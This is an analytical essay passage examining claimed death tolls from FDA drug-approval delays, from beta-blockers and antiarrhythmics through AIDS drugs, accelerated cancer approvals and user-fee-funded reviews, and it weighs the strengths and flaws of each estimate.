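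Kennedy explained that the agency suspected some beta-blockers of causing tumours, so it required long-term animal tests before it would let companies give them to large numbers of people. He added that some of them did now look like potential causes of tumours. The worry was sensible for a drug that someone with slightly raised blood pressure might take for thirty years, but much less so for people who had just survived a heart attack, of whom between one in ten and one in six would die within about two years.

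Nearly all the death counts concern those survivors. The first good sign that beta-blockers could help them came in 1974, from a Swedish trial of alprenolol in 230 patients. Seven of the 114 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 of the 116 who took a placebo. Chance could easily have produced a difference of that size, although the fall in sudden deaths was more impressive. A much larger international trial of another beta-blocker, practolol, followed in 1975. Taking the early trials together, Wardell thought that these two drugs cut deaths in the first year or two by about 40 per cent.

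In April 1981 Norwegian doctors published a trial of timolol, which had been on sale in Britain since 1974. They had randomly assigned 1,884 heart attack survivors to timolol or a placebo and followed them for an average of 17 months. Of the 945 on timolol, 98 died, compared with 152 of the 939 on placebo, which made the death rate on timolol more than a third lower. The FDA approved timolol for this use in November 1981 and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year.

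At a year's worth of lives for each year of delay, the death toll depends almost entirely on when the delay began.

| Start of the delay | End | Length | Lives a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timolol trial published, April 1981 | FDA approves timolol, November 1981 | 7 months | 6,500–10,000 | 4,000–5,800 |
| First trial evidence, 1974 | FDA approves timolol, 1981 | 7 years | 6,500–10,000 | 45,000–70,000 |
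| Beta-blockers on sale in Europe, 1967 | FDA approves propranolol for blood pressure, 1976 | 9 years | 10,000 | 90,000 |

Gieringer made the first two calculations. The third probably explains the more famous number in "100,000 Killed", the headline of a *Wall Street Journal* editorial about the FDA published on 2 November 1981. The agency's commissioner, Arthur Hayes, wrote to the paper in reply. Henninger, who wrote most of the paper's drug editorials in the 1980s, later gave the dates 1967 and 1976 and a figure of at least ten thousand lives a year. He did not calculate a total, but Kazman calls the same period a ten-year delay, and ten years at ten thousand lives a year comes to 100,000.

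That version is the weakest. In 1967 no trial had shown that a beta-blocker prevented deaths after a heart attack, and the fact that the drugs were on sale in Europe did not mean that doctors there used them for this purpose. Most of the 100,000 would have died before anyone had good reason to think the drugs would save them. The end date is also wrong, because the FDA's 1976 approval was for treating high blood pressure.

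Starting the count in 1974 is more defensible, but it assumes the FDA should have approved timolol on the basis of a trial of a different drug, alprenolol, in which 21 patients died. Wardell's complaint that the agency had held up research is stronger. American doctors could not get alprenolol or practolol even for experiments, and companies spent years re-examining propranolol's effects on angina and blood pressure, which cardiologists already knew. It is hard to say how much time was lost as a result. Norwegian researchers, who did not need the FDA's permission, still took until 1981 to settle whether timolol saved lives.

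That leaves the seven months after April 1981, when the evidence was good and the agency only had to review it. Even for this period, 4,000 to 5,800 is an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone who could benefit would have started taking timolol immediately.

It also leaves out propranolol. American pharmacies had stocked the drug since 1967, and doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA has not approved (off-label prescribing). In 1976 a leading cardiologist, John Ross, urged colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* to seriously consider propranolol for patients after certain heart attacks. He was extrapolating from the practolol trial, because nobody had finished one with propranolol. The National Institutes of Health stopped its $25 million propranolol trial early, in October 1981, because the drug was plainly working. Of the 1,916 patients on propranolol,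 138 had died, compared with 188 of the 1,921 on placebo.

So for fourteen years Americans had been able to buy a beta-blocker that would have done much of what timolol did. They mostly did not know that it would help after a heart attack. Gieringer admits in a footnote that doctors could have prescribed it, but says they are usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for a use the FDA has not approved. The rules also stopped the manufacturer from advertising such a use. Both points are fair, so some of the deaths did result from the wait for approval. But nobody has counted those deaths, which were limited to patients whose doctors would have prescribed a beta-blocker after FDA approval and not on evidence in a medical journal alone.

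### Ten thousand lives a year, and practolol

The figure of ten thousand lives a year came from Wardell, who was writing specifically about practolol. He first gave it in a letter of February 1976, repeated it in his reply to Kennedy, and changed it to "at least 10,000" in 1979. Later writers often omit the drug's name; Henninger, for example, says that beta-blockers would have saved that many.

Practolol was the beta-blocker that harmed patients. British doctors began prescribing it around 1970. Some patients who took the tablets for a long time suffered damage to their eyes, skin or the lining of the abdomen, and about 1,000 of them made claims, 100 of which Gieringer classes as severe. Patients had used the drug for a combined 250,000 years before doctors recognised the harm. By 1978 Britain had restricted it to injections in hospital. Its maker never applied to sell it in the United States.

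Wardell knew all this and argued that doctors could now keep the harm very small compared with the benefit. If practolol really would have saved 10,000 Americans a year, he was right that it was worth having. The United States has about four times as many people as Britain, so similar use might have led to some 4,000 claims, most for nonfatal injuries. But doctors could limit the harm by then because they had learned about it from British patients. If the FDA had approved practolol in 1970, Americans would have taken it before anyone knew about the harm, many of them for angina or high blood pressure, with much less to gain.

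Kennedy cited practolol as a danger that American caution had avoided, while Wardell used the same drug to show that caution had lost lives. Both were right in part, since practolol injured some patients and would have saved others. The figure of ten thousand lives is plausible as an order of magnitude for beta-blockers in general, because the FDA's own estimate for timolol five years later was close to it. Alprenolol is the better drug for Wardell's argument, since he said it would have offered a similar benefit without the injuries.

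### Heart drugs that raised the death rate

Wardell's list also included drugs for irregular heartbeats, which often cause death in people with heart disease. Wardell complained that the FDA had approved only two such drugs between 1962 and 1975, and that a third had been held up at the agency since 1968. This implied that the delay was causing deaths too. The idea seemed plausible because heart-attack survivors who have many irregular beats are more likely to die suddenly, so a drug that suppresses the beats ought to protect them.

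By the mid-1980s the FDA had approved two powerful drugs of this type, encainide and flecainide, on evidence that they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Suppressing irregular beats was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, which here was staying alive. Doctors gave the drugs to many people who had survived heart attacks.

The US government's heart institute then ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, to find out whether this was saving lives. It recruited heart-attack survivors who had frequent irregular beats but few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those whose irregular beats were suppressed by a drug entered the main trial. Doctors then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take an identical-looking placebo. This design gave the drugs an advantage, because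 it excluded patients for whom they had visibly failed.

The institute stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had the intended effect on the heartbeat but more than doubled the death rate. At that rate, giving them to 100,000 such patients for ten months would have caused about 4,800 extra deaths.

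Someone applying the beta-blocker arithmetic to flecainide in 1984 would have taken the number of sudden deaths after heart attacks, assumed that the drug prevented a good share of them, and multiplied by the years of delay. They would have blamed the FDA for thousands of deaths, when for these patients the delay had been saving lives. The timolol estimate does not have this fault, because the Norwegian trial counted deaths directly. But CAST does not show that slower review is safer. The FDA had reviewed and approved both drugs, and CAST exposed their danger after approval by counting deaths.

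Another of Wardell's examples, aspirin, eventually held up better. In 1969 an FDA reviewer blocked a drug company's plan to test whether it prevented second heart attacks, and the government began its own $16 million trial only in 1974. Wardell wrote that if the trial confirmed the benefit, the toll of those lost years would prove "extremely high". The results showed no benefit when they appeared in 1980, so anyone counting the delay's victims then would have found none. Larger trials later in the decade showed that aspirin does save lives.

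### Gieringer's count for the whole country

All these numbers are for single drugs, which critics chose because the delays looked bad. In 1985 Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford, tried to estimate the harm from delay across all drugs and compare it with the disasters that the FDA had prevented. Unlike Peltzman, he counted lives instead of dollars.

He began with official death rates for eleven diseases in 1950, 1960 and 1977. He then asked doctors and pharmacologists how much of the fall in each rate was due to drugs introduced since 1950, and reduced their figures where death rates had already been falling or where the experts disagreed. He calls the results "best guess" estimates.

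| Disease | Deaths per 100,000 in 1950 | Deaths per 100,000 in 1977 | Part of the fall credited to drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 74.8 | 24.0 | 16–33 |
| Stroke | 142.0 | 84.0 | 23–39 |
| Tuberculosis | 23.4 | 1.4 | 7–14 |
| Pneumonia | 32.6 | 23.1 | 2–6 |
| All eleven diseases | | | 50–102 |

About three-quarters of the total comes from blood pressure and stroke, where he could check the experts' estimates. A quarter of American adults had high blood pressure, and they suffered 85 per cent of the strokes. Treatment cut their risk to a third or a quarter of what it had been. Surveys suggested that drugs had brought blood pressure under control in another 25 to 40 per cent of them since 1960. From these figures he calculated that drugs had reduced stroke deaths by 15 to 24 per cent over that period, almost exactly what the experts had told him.

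Gieringer then used the fall in death rates to estimate the deaths caused by delay. If drugs lowered the death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 over 27 years, they lowered it by an average of roughly 1.9 to 3.8 each year. Had every drug arrived a year later, the death rate in any given year would have been higher by that amount, which means 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year in a population of about 200 million. Gieringer gives the total as 37,000 to 76,000 lives per decade for each year of delay, or 32,000 to 65,000 without tuberculosis, whose first effective drugs came before 1950.

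He then multiplied by the FDA's average approval time for important drugs, which reports put at 8 to 19 months after the agency's recent reforms. A delay of 8 months gives 21,000 to 51,000 lives lost per decade, and 19 months gives 51,000 to 120,000. The low end of his overall range, 21,000 to 120,000, assumes the shortest delay and the lowest estimate of drugs' benefits, which excludes tuberculosis, while the high end assumes the longest delay and the highest estimate.

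To estimate the FDA's benefit, he listed every incident since 1950 in which a new drug had killed or disabled at least 100 people anywhere in the world. The three that stood out were thalidomide; a concentrated isoproterenol inhaler for asthma, which killed some 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere in the 1960s; and clioquinol, a diarrhoea drug that left thousands of Japanese people crippled or blind. All three did most of their harm in countries with looser rules, so he credited the FDA with the difference between those countries' casualties and America's, which came to about 5,000 per decade, or 10,000 at most.

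By these figures, delay caused at least twice as many deaths as regulation prevented, and perhaps more than twenty times as many. However, the benefits are measured in casualties, most of whom survived, while the harms are all deaths, so a comparison of deaths alone would look worse for the FDA. He estimated that if the United States had had the casualty rates of other developed countries, only about 1,000 more Americans would have died over thirty years.

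Correcting another mismatch would favour the FDA. Gieringer measures the FDA's benefits against those of foreign regulators, but its delays against no delay at all. The GAO figures allow a fairer comparison. The FDA took 18 months longer than Britain to approve important drugs, 7 months longer than Canada, and 5 months less than Sweden. At his rates, the extra delay caused 48,000 to 114,000 deaths per decade compared with Britain, and 19,000 to 44,000 compared with Canada. Both ranges are still well above 10,000, so the correction changes the conclusion only for Sweden.

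CAST suggests a more serious gap in the list of disasters. Every drug on the list caused harm unusual enough for doctors to notice, such as missing limbs or sudden blindness. A drug that kills heart patients a little faster gives doctors nothing unusual to notice, since heart patients often die anyway. Encainide and flecainide would never have appeared on such a list without a trial, and a country that let in more untested drugs would probably have had more like them. The benefit of the FDA preventing this kind of harm could be small or very large, and Gieringer's method cannot be used to determine which.

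He does not give the FDA full credit even for the three disasters. The agency had stopped only thalidomide, and he thinks that may have been luck, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show the harm to the fetus. Tighter review could probably have prevented the clioquinol injuries. The inhaler deaths came from overuse outside hospitals, and he doubts that any testing before sale would have revealed the danger.

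His most important caveat about the estimate of lives lost to delay is that most of the fall in deaths came from drugs that the FDA had approved before 1962, when its delays were short. The calculation applies later delays to those drugs, so the 21,000 to 120,000 are people who would have died if the drugs of the 1950s had faced the FDA of the 1980s, not people who actually died waiting. The number describes the real losses only if later drugs were about as valuable. Gieringer thought they might be, and mentioned beta-blockers, the ulcer drug cimetidine and new cancer treatments.

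Approval also did not always determine when patients benefited. Blood-pressure drugs had been available for years by the early 1960s, when only 12 per cent of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control. The share reached 45 per cent or more after a national education campaign in the early 1970s. Delaying approval by a year in the 1950s would not necessarily have delayed that campaign. (He suspects the FDA slowed progress here too, by approving the drugs only for severe cases.) Blood pressure and stroke make up most of the total, so this is a major reason to think the estimate is too high.

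Other omissions make the estimate too low. It leaves out cancer drugs, drugs that companies abandoned, and people whom a stroke or polio disabled but did not kill. Gieringer concluded that delay might lead to the loss of "tens of thousands of lives per decade" and asked readers to treat the results with caution. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* credits him with an estimate in "the hundreds of thousands" from delay alone. His figures reach that level only if one takes a figure near the top of the range and adds up two decades.

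### Kazman's audits

Kazman repeated his misoprostol audit for streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. About 700,000 Americans a year went into hospital with a heart attack, and 9 per cent of them died there. The drug reduced those deaths by 18 per cent, so it could save some 11,000 people a year. The FDA approved it in November 1987, two years after the application, so Kazman put the number of lives lost to the delay at 22,000 in the Competitive Enterprise Institute article.

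The start date is a problem here, as it was for timolol. The 18 per cent figure comes from a very large Italian trial published in February 1986, some months after the application had gone in. The calculation also assumes that every patient would have received the drug, although it works best in the first few hours and many people reach hospital too late. Six of the 24 months are harder to excuse, because the FDA's outside advisers recommended approval in May 1987 and the agency did not act until November.

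In the 1990s the institute extended the argument to interleukin-2, a treatment for advanced kidney cancer. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* reproduces a list of sixteen drugs and devices, including interleukin-2, whose delay had supposedly killed thousands of patients. Most had been on sale in other countries for at least a year. Several, such as the diabetes drug Glucophage, became standard treatments. But the list also includes citicoline, for strokes, and Panorex, for colon cancer. Both later failed in large trials, and the FDA has never approved either.

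## AIDS activism and approval on early evidence

Unlike most of the heart patients in the beta-blocker counts, people with AIDS in the 1980s often knew which drugs they were waiting for, and some carried them home from abroad. By October 1988 the disease had killed 45,000 Americans, and a newly diagnosed patient could expect to live about three years, according to *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), a history from the Washington public broadcaster WETA. The FDA had approved one drug against the virus, AZT. Under pressure from patients, it then released several others on much weaker evidence than it usually required. Researchers kept testing most of these drugs after their release, so we can check what the shorter wait achieved.

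### The protest at the FDA

Activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, in 1987. On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 of its supporters surrounded the FDA's headquarters outside Washington. Some lay down under cardboard tombstones that read "Killed by FDA" and "I got the placebo", and police arrested about 175 people. The organisers had briefed journalists, and protesters held placards naming their home states so that each local station could interview someone from its own area. These were identifiable victims in Seidman's sense.

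The organisers also gave demonstrators a handbook of more than forty pages on how the agency approved drugs. ACT UP wanted faster approval once a drug had proved safe and there was reason to think it worked. It wanted trials to include a wider range of patients, and it wanted insurers to pay for experimental treatment. It also wanted an end to placebo trials, arguing that researchers could compare a new drug with an existing one and leave nobody untreated.

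ACT UP did not want to abolish the efficacy requirement. One member, Jim Eigo, told a government committee in 1989 that the group disagreed with "the radical deregulators of the right", who would flood the market with safe but useless AIDS drugs. The committee's chairman was Louis Lasagna, who had helped Wardell list the drugs missing from American pharmacies. The activist Mark Harrington reprints Eigo's remark in a collection of documents, Harrington (2001), *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*. Conservatives supported the protesters anyway, and groups including the Heritage Foundation argued for deregulating AIDS drugs.

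Eight days after the protest, the FDA announced that it might let companies skip the last phase of trials when a drug for a deadly disease did well in the earlier ones. It expected this to cut a process of three to seven years by a third to a half. The protest probably affected the timing more than the content. The plan grew out of a request from a task force under Vice President George Bush, who was then running for president, and the commissioner said he had been working on it for four years (*FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*, Los Angeles Times). Donald Abrams, a San Francisco AIDS doctor, pointed out that the plan merely formalised how the agency had already treated AZT. Congressman Henry Waxman warned that smaller, faster trials would identify "only the obviously helpful or obviously dangerous drugs".

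### AZT for the sick and for the well

AZT, also called zidovudine, clearly helped people who were already very ill. Researchers randomly assigned 282 patients with AIDS or an advanced related illness to AZT or a placebo, planning to treat each for 24 weeks. They stopped the trial when only 27 patients had completed the 24 weeks. By then 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with 1 of the 145 on AZT, according to *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987). The drug could seriously damage the bone marrow, but for these patients the benefit outweighed that risk.

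That result strongly supports speed, since another year of testing would have led to more deaths and added little evidence. It gives weaker support to ACT UP's position on placebos, because the trial produced an answer quickly by including a placebo group and counting deaths.

Many more people carried the virus, HIV, without symptoms, and doctors hoped that AZT would keep them well. An American trial seemed to confirm this. After an average of 55 weeks, 33 of 428 people on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 of 453 on a low dose of AZT. The organisers stopped the trial early, in 1989, and declared the drug safe and effective for such people. But the trial's report, *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990), said that further study was needed to learn whether treated patients lived longer.

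A larger European trial, Concorde, was already under way. Between 1988 and 1991, doctors in Britain, Ireland and France randomly assigned 1,749 people without symptoms either to start AZT immediately or to take a placebo and start AZT only when they fell ill. After the American result, the organisers also let doctors give AZT to people in the second group whose blood counts stayed low. The organisers followed participants for a median of 3.3 years.

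| Result in Concorde | AZT immediately | AZT deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 877 | 872 |
| Share of time before illness spent on AZT | 81% | 16% |
| Alive after three years | 92% | 94% |
| AIDS or death within three years | 18% | 18% |
| Stopped the trial capsules because of side effects | 99 | 38 |

The small difference in survival could easily be chance. *Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) found signs of an early benefit that soon faded. This probably explains the American result, because a trial that lasts about a year can detect a delay in illness without showing that the delay is temporary. Concorde was not a perfect test of the American treatment, because it used twice the low dose and nearly half of the deferred group eventually took AZT. But *A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* (1992), which reported an American trial in people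 with early symptoms, similarly found that AZT delayed AIDS without improving survival.

The early evidence on AZT was right for people with AIDS but misleading for people who still felt well. Those who started early took a toxic drug for years without lasting benefit, though Concorde does not show that it shortened their lives.

The trial also cast doubt on a measurement that had become central to approving AIDS drugs. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, so a rising CD4 count looks like recovery, and researchers used it as a surrogate endpoint. After three months, people who started AZT immediately had gained 20 cells per microlitre of blood, while the others had lost 9. The gap of 29 cells persisted for up to three years, yet the people who started immediately did no better. The heart drugs in CAST had also improved a surrogate measurement without helping patients.

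### ddI, ddC and the rule of 1992

By the time the Concorde results came out, the FDA had begun approving drugs based on CD4 counts. It had first made unapproved drugs easier to get. A programme from 1987 let some AIDS patients buy drugs still in trials at cost, and the agency relaxed its rules on importing medicines for personal use (Edgar and Rothman, 1990, *New Rules for New Drugs*). The "parallel track", which activists negotiated with health officials after the protest, went further by letting doctors prescribe a drug to patients outside its trial while the trial was still running.

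ddI, a chemical relative of AZT, was the first big test. From 1989 some 16,000 people took it through the parallel track, according to an essay by Harrington (1996). The FDA approved it in 1991, after a trial in patients who had already been taking AZT. Those who switched to ddI had gained about 15 CD4 cells after eight weeks, while the counts of those who stayed on AZT kept falling. A year later the same trial showed that switching did help patients, though only modestly.

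That 15-cell gain was followed by a real benefit, although the larger gap in Concorde was not. The same change in a blood count can evidently mean different things in different patients. Harrington thought a much larger trial would have been better. If many of those 16,000 people had joined one, they would have had a chance of getting the drug, and doctors would have known whether it worked within six months instead of three years.

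In 1992 the FDA made the approach it had used for ddI a general rule, called accelerated approval. It could now approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company had to promise to confirm the benefit in further trials after the drug went on sale.

Roche, the first company to benefit, never ran the follow-up studies it had promised for its drug ddC. The evidence for ddC was poor. In the only solid trial, twice as many patients had died in the first year on ddC as on AZT, and the case for combining the two drugs relied on CD4 counts from very small groups. Harrington, the patients' representative on the FDA's advisory committee, voted for the combination because so many patients wanted it, although he saw no evidence that it worked. In 1993 government-funded researchers found that adding ddC to AZT was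 no better than AZT alone in patients who had already been taking AZT.

Harrington pointed out the weakness in the bargain. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little to gain from a trial that might show it doesn't work, and he thought the FDA would find it almost impossible to withdraw a drug unless its side effects were horrific. At a 1994 hearing on d4T, another relative of AZT, the committee's chair asked whether evidence was required, and the FDA's head of antiviral drugs said it was not.

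### The argument over saquinavir

Roche's next drug, saquinavir, divided the activists. It was the first protease inhibitor, a class of drugs that attack a different part of the virus from AZT and its relatives. By mid-1994 fewer than 300 patients had taken it, all for less than six months, and it seemed about as good as ddC. Roche prepared to apply for accelerated approval.

On 16 June 1994 the Treatment Action Group (TAG) and three other AIDS organisations wrote to the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, asking him not to invite the application yet. Peter Staley, one of TAG's founders, had climbed the front of the FDA building in 1988 to hang ACT UP's banner. TAG now proposed a trial of 18,000 people lasting two to five years. Everyone would receive standard care, half would also take a protease inhibitor and half a placebo, and researchers would count deaths and cases of AIDS. Time's *Let's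 Not Be Too Hasty* quoted TAG's Spencer Cox as saying "We were naive" and "There are standards for a reason."

Other activists were furious. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a San Francisco advocacy group, wanted protease inhibitors approved as fast as possible, even if nobody knew how well they worked. More than 50 organisations joined the campaign to defend accelerated approval, according to *Protease Inhibited*, an article in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. One anonymous leaflet called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". But the two sides were partly arguing about different patients. *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) quotes an activist who had expected to have a protease inhibitor in his medicine cabinet by November. Harrington replied that most people with HIV were not like the activists who attended FDA hearings, and that many did not want a toxic and expensive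 drug without evidence that it helped.

Roche rejected the 18,000-person trial but doubled one of its own from 1,500 patients to 3,000. It applied for approval of saquinavir in 1995, this time with TAG's support, and the FDA (1995) approved the drug that December after 97 days.

Harrington believes the extra time did good. The body absorbed saquinavir poorly, and a weak dose lets the virus evolve resistance. He argues that if the drug had come out a year earlier, thousands of people would have developed virus that also resisted ritonavir and indinavir, the much stronger protease inhibitors that arrived in early 1996. He was defending his own campaign, but the mechanism is plausible.

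The concern about resistance applies only to patients who would have lived until 1996 anyway. Roche released results that May showing that even saquinavir prolonged the lives of people with advanced disease when they took it with an older drug. Later resistance was irrelevant to someone who died in 1995, and saquinavir might have kept them alive long enough to receive better treatment. The year's wait therefore probably led to some deaths and prevented others, and there seems to be no count of either.

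### Fast reviews, and what an earlier cure would have been worth

The FDA reviewed ritonavir in 72 days, according to BioWorld, and indinavir in 42, according to POZ. Despite the fast review, ritonavir had the best evidence of any AIDS drug since AZT. Its maker, Abbott, had used a trial design from TAG in which patients added either ritonavir or a placebo to whatever older drugs they chose. Ritonavir halved the risk of death over six months. The trial could show this quickly because Abbott had enrolled people with advanced AIDS, among whom deaths were common. The FDA gave ritonavir full approval the day after its hearing, without needing a surrogate endpoint. Indinavir had only surrogate evidence at that point and received accelerated approval.

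When doctors combined the new drugs with older ones, the amount of virus in many patients' blood fell by 99 per cent or more. In *Cost of Caution*, the economists Sun and Philipson (2010) estimated that having this combination therapy one year sooner would have been worth $19 billion, or $16,000 per patient, and three years sooner $53 billion, or $46,000 per patient. Their report for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, counts only longer life, not better health, so in that respect the figures are low.

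The estimate is in dollars, so converting it to life-years depends on the value placed on a year of life. At the commonly used figure of $100,000, $19 billion represents about 190,000 life-years, or roughly two months for each of some 1.2 million patients. That is a very large loss, but faster FDA reviews could not have brought the first three protease inhibitors forward by a year, because the agency spent only 42 to 97 days on each. Saving a year would have required shortening the trials or the laboratory work before them. Sun and Philipson discuss shortening the final phase of trials, but a year less testing might also have put weak doses on sale, as nearly happened with saquinavir.

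They also chose HIV therapy and two cancer drugs because these were great successes. The same calculation for ddC would give a value of about zero, or a negative one once side effects are included. Nobody at the FDA could have been sure in advance which drugs would succeed. They propose, among other remedies, relying more on biological measurements such as CD4 counts, which had misled doctors about AZT.

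### Accelerated approval since AIDS

Cancer drugs now account for most accelerated approvals. The usual surrogate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink, which researchers can measure long before they know whether patients live longer. Two recent studies tracked what happened to these approvals. Both count "indications", meaning uses of a drug against a particular cancer, so one drug may appear several times. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers the programme from its start. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers a shorter period but also estimates how much life patients gained.

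| Outcome by late 2024 | Tibau and colleagues, approvals 1992–2022 | Naci and colleagues, approvals 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | 166 | 90 |
| Converted to regular approval | 102 | 51 |
| Withdrawn | 30 | 16 |
| Still awaiting a decision | 34 | 23 |
| Shown to lengthen life | 34 of the 102 converted | 27 |

Of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions to regular approval that Tibau and colleagues examined, only 35 reported quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. The FDA often accepts a second surrogate result as confirmation, so a drug can win regular approval without anyone showing that patients live longer or feel better. Some of these drugs may still help. In cancer trials, patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, which can hide a gain in survival.

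Confirmation took a median of 3.1 years, and withdrawal 3.8. Drugs that lengthened life were confirmed faster, in about 2.2 years. The median was 2.8 years when the company had started its confirmatory trial before the accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it had not. Part of that difference may exist because companies hurry with trials they expect to succeed. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that the trial be under way before accelerated approval, which addresses the problem Harrington had described thirty years earlier.

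Naci and colleagues come closest to measuring how much life patients would have lost by waiting. They estimated how many people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for Americans over 65, took each drug between its accelerated approval and its conversion to regular approval or withdrawal. They used trial results to calculate how much longer those patients lived than they would have on the standard treatment. About 179,000 people gained some 76,000 life-years, an average of five months each.

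Unlike the estimate for HIV therapy, this total includes the failures. More than half of the patients took drugs that had not been shown to extend life, and 17 per cent took them for uses that the companies later withdrew. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the gain. If the FDA had demanded final proof before every approval, the loss would have come mainly from delaying those three.

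The total is calculated as if each drug would otherwise have arrived only on the date of its conversion. This may make it too high, because a company that could not sell its drug would have had good reason to finish the trial sooner. But the total may also be too low, because drugs without survival data are counted as having no benefit. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. The cost per life-year ranged from $26,000 for melanoma drugs to $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

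The FDA also requires companies to do further studies of some drugs it approves through its ordinary route, and these requirements are just as hard to enforce. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts thought this a mistake, partly because the safety data were limited. It ordered a safety study of 300 patients, partly to look for liver damage. By the autumn of 2025 the company had enrolled 21, Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. The agency had meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, and in April 2026 it proposed to withdraw its approval.

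## Review deadlines paid for by drug companies, and Vioxx

Accelerated approval shortened the trials of drugs for some serious diseases. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act, also from 1992, sped up the FDA's review of almost every new drug without changing the trials. It let the agency charge companies for reviews and spend the money on more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to work to deadlines. Because the change affected hundreds of drugs, economists could try to estimate the overall value of faster review, including the drugs that turned out badly.

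### Fees and deadlines

In 1993 a company paid $100,000 to submit an application with clinical data, plus yearly charges for its products and factories. By 2004 the application fee had risen to $573,500. Small firms and makers of drugs for rare diseases could get exemptions. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007).

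The FDA promised to review 90 per cent of "priority" applications, those for drugs that looked like a real improvement, within six months, and 90 per cent of the others within twelve months, later cut to ten. The agency only has to give an answer by the deadline. It can say no or send back a list of problems to fix, so approval often takes longer than the deadline suggests. No law punishes the FDA for being late, but the fees lapse every five years unless Congress renews them, and Congress looks at the agency's record on deadlines when it does.

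The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the Act to 9.9 months after 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024).

### How the months saved became life-years

Approval times were already falling before 1992, so the Act does not account for the whole improvement. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, tried to isolate its effect using 662 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2002. They related each drug's approval time to the year, the type of disease, its priority status and several other characteristics. Approval times fell by about 2 per cent a year before the Act, by 9 to 10 per cent a year in the five years after it, and by about 5 per cent a year in the next five. By removing the extra decline after 1992, the economists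 estimated how long the FDA would have taken over each drug without the Act.

This method resembles Peltzman's and has the same main weakness, because the estimated effect of the Act may include the effects of anything else that sped up reviews after 1992. But the estimate allows for differences between diseases, so the special treatment of AIDS drugs should not distort it much.

Philipson and colleagues then put a value on the time saved. They had American sales figures for 284 of the drugs from 1998 to 2002, and used the typical pattern of drug sales to estimate the rest of a 15-year sales life. They then delayed each drug's sales by the number of months the Act had saved, and compared the present value of the actual and delayed sales, discounting future money by 3 per cent a year. The actual sales were worth $1,149 billion and the delayed ones about $14 billion less. At that discount rate,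 the difference corresponds to an average saving of about five months.

The companies gained $11 billion after production costs and user fees. The benefit to patients was harder to estimate, because sales figures don't show how much more a drug is worth to patients than it costs them. The low estimate assumes that companies capture a drug's full value while they hold the patent, so patients gain only when cheap generics arrive. The high estimate assumes that patients also gain while the patent lasts, and gain more after it expires.

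| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to companies | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Gain to patients | $7 billion | $19 billion |
| Total (rounded separately) | $18 billion | $31 billion |
| Life-years, at $100,000 each | 180,000 | 310,000 |
| Life-years, at $300,000 each | 60,000 | 103,000 |

The fourth row gives the well-known result that faster review saved "the equivalent of" 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), lowered the bottom of the range to 140,000. The result is a sum of money divided by $100,000, the value assigned to a life-year. The economists did not count patients who lived longer because their drug arrived sooner, and, as in Peltzman's study, sales count the same whatever the drug treats. The companies' profits alone account for 110,000 of the life-years. The economists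 also considered valuing a life-year at $300,000, which cuts the result by two-thirds.

The method undervalues speed in one way. Gieringer treated a year's delay as a year of lost benefit, but this method assumes a delayed drug still gets its full 15 years of sales, only later, so without discounting, saving five months would have been worth nothing. That assumption makes sense for company revenue but not for a patient who dies during those five months. If the calculation had counted five months of average sales as lost, the gain in sales would have been more than twice as large. The life-year figure could therefore be too low for drugs that save lives, though it is certainly too high for drugs that don't.

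To assess the harm, Philipson and colleagues looked at nine drugs that companies had submitted under the Act and that later came off the market for safety reasons. They used the FDA's database of side effects, which relies largely on voluntary reports from doctors, patients and others.

| Withdrawn drug | Reported deaths | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Vioxx, a painkiller | 1,349 | 21,815 |
| Baycol, for high cholesterol | 883 | 14,086 |
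| Rezulin, for diabetes | 688 | 13,048 |
| Six others | 332 | 6,652 |
| Total | 3,252 | 55,601 |

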